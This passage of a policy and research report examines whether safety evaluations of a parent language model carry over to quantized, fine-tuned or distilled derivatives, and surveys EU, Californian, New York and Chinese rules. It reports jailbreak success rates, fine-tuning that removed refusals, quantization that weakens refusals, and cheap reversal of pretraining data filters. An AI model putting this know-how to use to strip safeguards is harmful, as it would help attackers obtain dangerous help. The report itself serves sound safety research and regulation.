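Singh wants anyone who claims equivalence to test against a declared margin, report churn beside the net change, compare the number of items tested with the number required, and publish the result for every item. Publishing every result lets other people check the claim or apply a stricter margin. Singh says the results for a few thousand items take up only a few megabytes.

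Safety results should be published with some care because the models' replies may contain dangerous instructions. Kaya published the labels and prompt identifiers but not the replies. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues plan to do much the same, but they will also publish a hash of each reply and share the text on request for research only.

Even the labels carry some risk, because they show which harmful requests a derivative answers. If the prompts are public, a developer can also train a derivative to pass. An evaluator could keep some prompts private and use them only for the final check, though outsiders would then have to trust that part of the result.

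### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

One study of a generic drug's blood levels can replace separate tests of many benefits and side effects, but no comparable test is known for language models. An evaluator has to measure refusals, stereotypes and dangerous capabilities separately, and a pass on one is weak evidence about the others.

Defenders of the comparison with generic drugs can answer that equivalence tests don't require an active molecule. Axelsson notes that it is often unclear which part of a psychotherapy helps patients, yet researchers still run equivalence trials by comparing patients' outcomes. Drug regulators also compare outcomes for some creams and other products that don't act through the blood. This is a good defence of the statistical method, but comparing outcomes loses much of the generic route's advantage. A generic maker who passes one blood-level study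 can rely on the original drug's whole safety record, while an AI developer who compares outcomes can rely only on the findings that the comparison covered.

Hostile users are a harder problem, because they keep looking for harmful requests the model will answer. If a jailbreak works on 1% of independent attempts, someone who tries it 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also switch methods. In the experiment with fewer experts, harmful answers from DeepSeek-V2-Lite rose by 6.6 points under one jailbreak and 13.1 under another. Under a jailbreak that dictates the opening words of the answer, harmful answers from Ling-lite rose by 12.5 points with the SafeStart repair, compared with 6.8 without it.

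The evaluator can attack both models with equal effort. A test can count how many harmful requests succeed within 100 attempts, rather than counting harmful answers to single prompts. It should use several kinds of jailbreak, including some the evaluator develops specifically against the derivative. If no more requests succeed against the derivative than against its parent, the derivative is probably no easier to break with those methods. But the confidence interval applies only to prompts like the ones tested, not to new kinds of attack.

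A drug also has approved uses and a recommended dose, whereas people can ask a chatbot for almost anything, so nobody can draw a random sample of all the ways people will use a derivative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety engineering relies on detailed specifications and predictable behaviour. But AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and its behaviour can change with the prompt or with fine-tuning.

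Defenders of bridging tests reply that the parent's evaluation has the same gap. They argue that a bridging test only has to show that the parent's findings still apply, not that the derivative is safe in every use. That seems right when both models serve the same purpose, as with a quantized copy of a general chatbot. It is much less convincing for a medical fine-tune that will answer questions nobody tested its parent on.

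Finally, matching the original is useful only if the original is acceptably safe. The FDA has already judged the original drug safe and effective for its approved uses, but Lee and colleagues warn that developers often compare AI systems with existing ones that nobody formally certified. In Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' main test, the original Qwen1.5-MoE answered 46.6% of the harmful requests under the jailbreak. A derivative could stay within a 3-percentage-point margin of that rate and still answer nearly half of the requests.

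## Can the parent be tested in advance for everything made from it?

Testing the parent can partly cover the models made from it. Before release, a developer can train its own model for harmful uses and see how dangerous it becomes. If even that version falls well short of a danger threshold, most derivatives probably will too. But this doesn't show that a derivative will still refuse harmful requests, and the result becomes less reliable as better tools, training methods and teacher models appear.

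### Testing the worst version first

Worst-case testing tries to cover all derivatives at once, whereas a bridging test must be repeated for each one. The developer chooses a threshold, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, then makes the most dangerous version of the parent it can with the money and skill a plausible attacker might have. If that version stays below the threshold, derivatives made with less money and skill should too, and would not need their own capability tests.

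This reasoning is incomplete because the developer wants an upper limit on how high other people's versions could score, but its own best attempt only establishes a lower limit. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on a test and the developer's highest score is 45. The conclusion holds only if nobody else can get 15 more points out of the model. It is much stronger when the developer tried hard and its highest score is far below the threshold.

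#### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI did try hard. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, and used reinforcement learning to make three kinds of derivative:

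- **No refusals:** they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability.
- **Biology:** they also trained it on specialist biology tasks and on using a web browser.
- **Cybersecurity:** they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, with a browser and a command line.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets danger thresholds for its models, defines "High" capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The biology tests also included three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

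The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed an attack in the simulated computer networks without hints.

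An internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. On one test about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. A developer who tested only the released model could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

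Wallace and colleagues may still have underestimated the worst case, because they had fairly little specialist training data, used simple tools, and didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival open models, because they didn't fine-tune those models in the same way.

#### A later release, and a moving standard

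Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did a similar study before it released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

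That conclusion is relative to what was already available when Inkling was assessed. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss, but also used a fixed threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each looked acceptable by this kind of comparison. A fixed threshold prevents this, much as comparing every generic drug with the original keeps small differences from adding up.

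A relative finding, such as "no worse than other open models in July 2026", is also of little use to someone who makes a derivative, because it does not show whether the parent, or anything made from it, is dangerous.

### Capability findings and safeguard findings

Inkling comes as a 16-bit file and a 4-bit file. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives one set of safety results for both. The company tested versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate what it could do without safeguards. It is reasonable to apply those findings to the 4-bit file, because rounding the weights (quantization) seldom adds ability. The model card also reports a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests. Applying that score to the 4-bit file is much riskier, because some quantized models refuse fewer harmful requests while keeping their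 quality.

The two kinds of finding carry over differently for other changes too:

| Change to the parent | "It lacks a dangerous capability" | "It refuses harmful requests" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization or pruning | Usually carries over | Needs a check |
| Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject | Usually carries over | Needs a check |
| Training on the dangerous subject, or a lot more general training | Carries over only if the developer tested training at least as strong | Needs a new test |
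| Distillation from a stronger model | Carries over only if the developer allowed for such a teacher | Needs a new test |
| Better tools or agent software | Carries over only if the developer tested comparable tools | Needs a check |

Even the first row has exceptions. Quantization can restore knowledge that a developer removed by unlearning. A compressed copy can also be more useful to an attacker without being more capable, because it is cheaper to run, which allows more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

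#### Better tools

In the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss often failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Better agent software could plausibly fix some of these faults without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues tried a few ways to improve the model's scores, including having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than 4 points, but they acknowledge that more elaborate agent software has improved results in other studies.

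A developer can't test software that doesn't exist yet. A developer that finds low capability should therefore record which tools it used, and someone should repeat the test when much better tools appear.

#### Further training

Further training can greatly change what a model can do, as Moonshot's Kimi models show. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on its later training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version of K3.1 Pro trained without any special precautions solved 90.5%.

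Moonshot hadn't set out to make a hacking model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the increase in hacking ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. NIST, the US standards institute, had also tested K3, estimating its cyber capability from 41 exploit-development tasks. Those results couldn't have carried over to K3.1 Pro, even though it was made from K3.

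Few downstream developers could afford to train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters on that scale. A worst-case test that assumes an attacker with a million-dollar budget could still be valid for most of them, but it would not cover a derivative made by another AI company or the original developer's next version.

Developers know that their updates can push a model past a capability threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind warned, in the model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, that revisions over the next few months could reach a critical capability level. The paper also cites Anthropic's decision to activate stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Only a developer that keeps the weights to itself can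 activate such protections.

#### Stronger teachers

A derivative can also learn from a model stronger than its parent, through distillation. If the stronger model is open, this may add little risk, because an attacker could use that model directly unless it is too large for them to run. Distillation matters more when the stronger model is closed, because the derivative has none of the filters and monitoring around that model.

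Those filters can also limit what the student learns. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse than leading US models at cyber exploits. This explanation would make sense if Fable's safeguards blocked the relevant answers, but the accusation and the test results don't establish it.

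Teacher models also improve quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. A worst-case test run a year ago could not have used today's open models as teachers.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to make a model's lack of dangerous capability more likely to persist in its derivatives by removing dangerous material from the training data. A model that never learned the material has no hidden knowledge of it for rounding or harmless fine-tuning to bring back. If the filtering works, derivatives should also lack that knowledge by default.

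O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In the other version, they used a small AI classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about biological threats, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

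They then fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models' knowledge of biological threats did not increase, whereas safeguards that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after training quickly stopped working. This is good evidence that the effect of filtering lasts in ordinary derivatives, whose makers aren't trying to restore the missing knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining fairly well, through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool can supply some of what the filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could read the information directly, which limits how much the model adds. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

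#### How much it costs to undo

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps takes roughly 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. They estimate that reversing O'Brien's filter costs less than $100 for someone who has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

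Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences rather than text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their predictions for others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

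More thorough data filtering increases the computing power a model needs to learn the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

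Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by repeatedly training a model to get worse at medical text while it learned everything else. They measured how much medical text it then took to bring a model with about 1 billion parameters back to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 150,000 |
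| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with active suppression during training | 2,090,000 |

Undoing active suppression took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone. But even that amount, 2 million tokens, is only 0.01% of the about 20 billion tokens used in the original training.

These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in O'Brien's experiment, but the two experiments used different models, subjects and measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns the facts. When tested on medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model remained worse than the filtered one throughout the retraining.

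Filtering training data can therefore support a claim about typical derivatives, but not one about what a determined person could make. A developer that relies on filtering for a worst-case claim needs to train the model on the material that was filtered out and test it again.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried data removal on a much larger model, K3.1 Pro. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that push the limits of cyber capability (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). It removed security-related material from two later stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. The released model solved 81% of the hacking tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version trained with that material.

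The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also put K3.1 Pro's score below that of a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% in Moonshot's tests. But the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase over K3. Because K3.1 Pro started from K3, removing data from later stages could not erase knowledge already in K3.

Filtering training data may also work less well for hacking than for biology. A model can't easily work out an obscure laboratory fact that it never read, but finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing and debugging one. Thinking Machines Lab is hopeful about data filtering only for dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and it calls even that an open research question.

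Moonshot's 81% applies to the model as released. To get a worst-case figure, someone would have to fine-tune K3.1 Pro on the kind of security material Moonshot removed and then repeat the hacking test.

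## What do laws and official codes require when a model is modified?

In the European Union, someone who quantizes or lightly fine-tunes another company's model usually has no duty under the AI Act to test the result for safety. The modifier takes on the original developer's duties only after a very large change, usually indicated by extra training that takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. California requires the developer of a frontier model to report on any "substantially modified version", but lets large developers set their own criteria for what counts. China has a lighter registration process for services built on a model already on file with its regulator.

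### The one-third threshold

The AI Act places most of its duties for AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, the Act classes it as having systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications).

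The Act does not state when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* addresses this. It was published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it carries. As an indicative threshold, the guidelines count a modification as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

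Suppose a developer trained a model with 400 billion weights on 12.5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × 400 billion × 12.5 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations. Someone who fine-tunes the model on 2.5 million tokens, perhaps several thousand short conversations, uses 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or two ten-millionths of the original total.

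| Change to a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train | Operations | Share of the original | Over one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 4 bits | Almost no training | About 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 2.5 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00002% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²² | 0.08% | No |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

Changes far below the threshold can do a lot of damage. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens, one pass over them would use only about a ten-millionth as many tokens as the original training. Yet fine-tuning on general instructions removed much of the model's refusal behaviour.

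If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power went into the original, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original that carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Above 10²³, the Commission normally counts a language model as general-purpose. These fixed limits are usually stricter than limits based on the real figure. In the example, the limit would fall from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so a modifier has some reason to find out the real figure.

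#### Who made the change

The threshold applies only when someone other than the provider modifies the model. The guidelines count everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. They mention distillation, quantization and merging as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends. On this reading, the 4-bit version of Inkling is not a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably not be one either, although further training made it far better at hacking. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk, so a change this large would call for a new assessment even if the model doesn't count as new.

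When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, it can be unclear who made the change. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor.

Merging and distillation are harder to fit into the calculation. When someone builds a model from existing weights, the guidelines add the computing power used to produce those weights to the new model's cumulative total. They don't specify whether it also counts as part of the modification. If it does, averaging two equally large models could cross the threshold, even though the averaging takes very little computing power. In distillation, the student's total excludes the computing power used to train the teacher but includes the power used to generate the teacher's answers, unless those answers are publicly available.

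#### What a new provider has to do

For a model without systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider has obligations only for its own change. It must document the change, summarize the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data, none of which involves safety testing.

If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, including safety evaluations. Modifiers below the threshold have no duty to evaluate the model under these rules, while those above it have nearly the same duties as OpenAI or Google. The rules contain no intermediate requirement similar to a bridging test.

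### Why the bar is so high

The European Commission wanted a rule that firms could check easily and that would not affect most of them. In its answers on the guidelines, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that most developers can build on existing models without excessive burden. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describe the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

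A threshold set as a fraction of the computing power used to train the original model also applies evenly to large and small models. A model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as many operations to train on the same data, so a fixed limit would more often catch people who modify large models.

The guidelines also give a reason more directly related to safety. The Commission thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk, so the modifier has to assess it. This seems to imply that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is plausible, at least for dangerous capabilities, if the provider has done worst-case fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is much less plausible for refusals, which can depend on the quantization method or even the random seed.

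#### What the critics say

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, accept the threshold as a clear baseline but argue that it isn't enough on its own. They point to emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning on narrow data changes a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly. Some changes involve no training, such as a new system prompt or a connection to a database. If a firm used hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk, the computing power involved might be too little to make the firm a provider. The original developer would not be responsible for fine-tuning it had no part in, so nobody would have to evaluate the resulting model.

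People who advise companies on the Act make similar objections. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, say the threshold may miss changes that take little computing power but greatly affect risk, and that modifiers may struggle to calculate it without information from the original developer. They also note that providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a firm that substantially modifies one of these models may have duties before the original developer does.

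The Commission can reply that the threshold is only an indication. Under the wording of the main test, someone who removed the refusals from a model with systemic risk might count as its provider, because doing so could significantly change the risk. But the Commission's answers on the guidelines tie provider status specifically to the one-third figure, and a small firm reading them would reasonably conclude that it did not have to do anything. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

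The rules leave another gap when developers split a model's training between them. Hacker and Holweg describe an earlier proposal under which a modifier would also become a provider if its training pushed the combined total past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. The final guidelines on modifiers contain no such rule. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so the company does not meet the indicative criterion for becoming the provider.

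#### Scanning for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add what they call consequence scanning, a structured look at what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found major risks. Connecting a chatbot to an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files would not, even though neither change involves training.

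This would catch a modifier who works with obviously dangerous material, but it would be less good at catching accidents. Hacker and Holweg say that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns, but Cao and colleagues found that training on harmless general instructions usually weakened refusals. Inspecting the data would not have revealed that. A scan of a quantized copy would have even less to examine, since its maker adds no data beyond a calibration sample and has no new purpose for the model. Someone has to test the model to find these failures.

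They also propose testing. The original developer would test the base model under standard conditions, and the modifier would test the adapted model for its intended use. Keeping a copy of the base model would help settle who was at fault, since an investigator could check whether it produced the same harmful answer. This check is close to the comparison between parent and derivative in a bridging test, although they want it mainly to divide responsibility.

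The critics also disagree with each other about repackaging. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that puts its own name on someone else's model should become its provider, even if it doesn't change the model. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under a new name, with its own prompts and document search. The company concluded that it was not the model's provider, because its changes did not significantly alter the model's risk.

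The answer matters more now than it did in 2025 because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). The AI Office has also published more answers on modified models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a modifier's duties may depend on how much it changed the model and on who controls the resulting system.

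### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe" models

The closest European equivalent to a bioequivalence rule is in a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help providers comply with the Act. Providers that sign the code can demonstrate compliance by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety and security part. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not listed as signatories.

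That part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models with systemic risk. Its Appendix 2 allows a signatory to compare a model with a "safe reference model", separately for each kind of risk, such as help with cyberattacks. To serve as a reference, a model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has the report.
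2. The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

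1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory can disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

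The signatory must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference.

This resembles a non-inferiority test, because a model can pass by being less capable than the reference. But the Code gives no numerical margin, number of test items or statistical method. One developer could treat an error of half a point as "negligible", while another could allow three points. The reference may also have less evidence behind it than an original drug has, because a model released before July 2025 can qualify as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment.

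#### Why weakened refusals could slip through

The benchmark condition can detect a gain in capability but not the loss of a safeguard. Suppose a developer compresses its reference model to 4 bits, and the copy refuses half as many requests for help with cyberattacks. The copy still meets the condition because its scores on programming and hacking benchmarks are the same or slightly lower.

The Code requires signatories to draw out a model's full capabilities when they evaluate it, for example by fine-tuning, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. If the developer does this properly for both models, the difference in refusals won't affect their scores on the hacking benchmark. In a careless test, the copy could score higher because it refuses fewer questions, and a model gets no credit for a question it refuses.

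The condition on known differences is therefore the most likely to exclude the weakened copy. It explicitly covers tendencies and safeguards, so a developer that had measured the loss could not claim to meet it. But a developer that never compared refusals might not know of any difference. The reference to "other reasonable grounds" limits this excuse, since published studies have found that some quantized models refuse much less than their parents. Still, the condition does not clearly require a signatory to measure refusals before claiming to meet it. The Code could close most of this gap by adding a refusal test to the benchmarks in the second condition.

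#### What the signatory no longer has to do

A signatory that shows a model to be similarly safe or safer can skip several duties for the risk in question:

- It does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.
- After release, it does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model to study that risk.
- It does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model.
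- It does not have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided the model qualifies for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The signatory still has to assess the risk itself and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. So the exemption mostly removes outside scrutiny, while the developer's own testing continues. Generic drugs are handled in almost the opposite way. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the large patient trials, but the FDA examines the study that replaces them.

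If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risk is unacceptable, the signatory has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the work it skipped. Drug regulators face the same problem when an original drug turns out to be unsafe. Six months is a long time for a model with public weights, because people could make thousands of derivatives before the missing tests are complete.

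#### One model, many versions

Under the Code's glossary, a model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a signatory assesses risk, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create that risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. In comparisons between models under Appendix 2, however, "model" means a single version. A developer therefore can't establish that its 4-bit version is similarly safe by testing only the 16-bit one.

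But the developer may never need to make that comparison. The guidelines treat a developer's own 4-bit version as the same model, so its release does not automatically require a new assessment. The developer must describe the versions in its report, including any differences in their risks and safeguards, and update the report if the model's capabilities or tendencies change materially. If the change is deliberate, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before release. The update and assessment therefore depend on whether the developer thinks quantization has changed the model materially, which it may not find out without testing.

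Other people who quantize the model are almost always below the one-third threshold, so the Code's duties don't apply to them. If they wanted to use Appendix 2 anyway, downloading the weights might not give them enough information about the original model. The procedure is really for providers with systemic-risk duties, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 of them.

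The Code requires signatories to make their safeguards robust enough for the way they plan to release a model, and it gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what those safeguards may face. A developer that publishes its weights should therefore consider malicious derivatives in its own assessment, but this requirement doesn't cover accidental damage in ordinary derivatives.

### High-risk systems

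The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. The rule covers the whole system, including the software around the model. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. Anyone who puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use also becomes its provider. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company whose personnel department screens a few job applicants with ChatGPT.

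The amount of computing power does not matter here. If a supplier replaced the model in its recruitment software with a 4-bit copy and the software became less accurate, that could be a substantial modification. The supplier could avoid this by describing and testing the change in the original assessment, much as makers of medical devices can with a predetermined change control plan. The Act therefore already has a test based on effects for some sensitive uses, while the rules for general-purpose models rely largely on how much computing power the modification used.

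Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the start date has moved. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The resulting package, the AI Omnibus, has since amended the Act, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

Liability law may give modifiers a reason to test even when the AI Act does not. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and could have to pay for harm that a defect causes.

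### The United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning or other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

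SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report. A developer could set a sensible rule, such as requiring a new report whenever refusals fall by more than a declared margin, but it could also exclude all quantized versions. Outsiders can at least read and criticize the rule.

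A firm that downloads a frontier model and compresses it appears to fall outside SB 53, because the firm has done far fewer than 10²⁶ operations of training. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, addressed derivatives more directly, defining "covered model derivatives" to include exact copies, copies with modifications other than fine-tuning, copies with limited fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

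SB 1047 would have shifted responsibility from the original developer to the modifier when fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model at the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that compute threshold is 30% of the original training compute, close to the fraction the European Commission later chose. Below the bill's fine-tuning thresholds, SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for the derivative, whereas the European guidelines mainly remove the modifier's duties. Open-weight developers objected that they could not control what others did with their models. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models while smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

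New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, covered very large models and smaller models distilled from them, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power. This addressed a weakness of thresholds based on training, since a distilled model can acquire much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, so the distillation clause is best read as evidence of what the legislature originally wanted.

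### China

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must file any service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing involves a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments sets absolute limits. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The questions reflect the government's concerns, including political ones, so passing is not evidence of safety in the sense used by most of the studies above.

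A company whose product directly calls a model already on file can complete a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. It must also show users which model the product uses. In effect, the model's assessment carries over to the product.

This makes some sense when the weights stay the same, but repackaging can still change behaviour. In Gringras's experiment, Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 percentage points when agent software split up the task. A drop of that size on the regulator's questions would take a product below the 95% standard even if the filed model met it. A company that retrains the weights can't assume it qualifies for the lighter route, because it is no longer directly calling the filed model.

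### Ways to regulate the people who modify models

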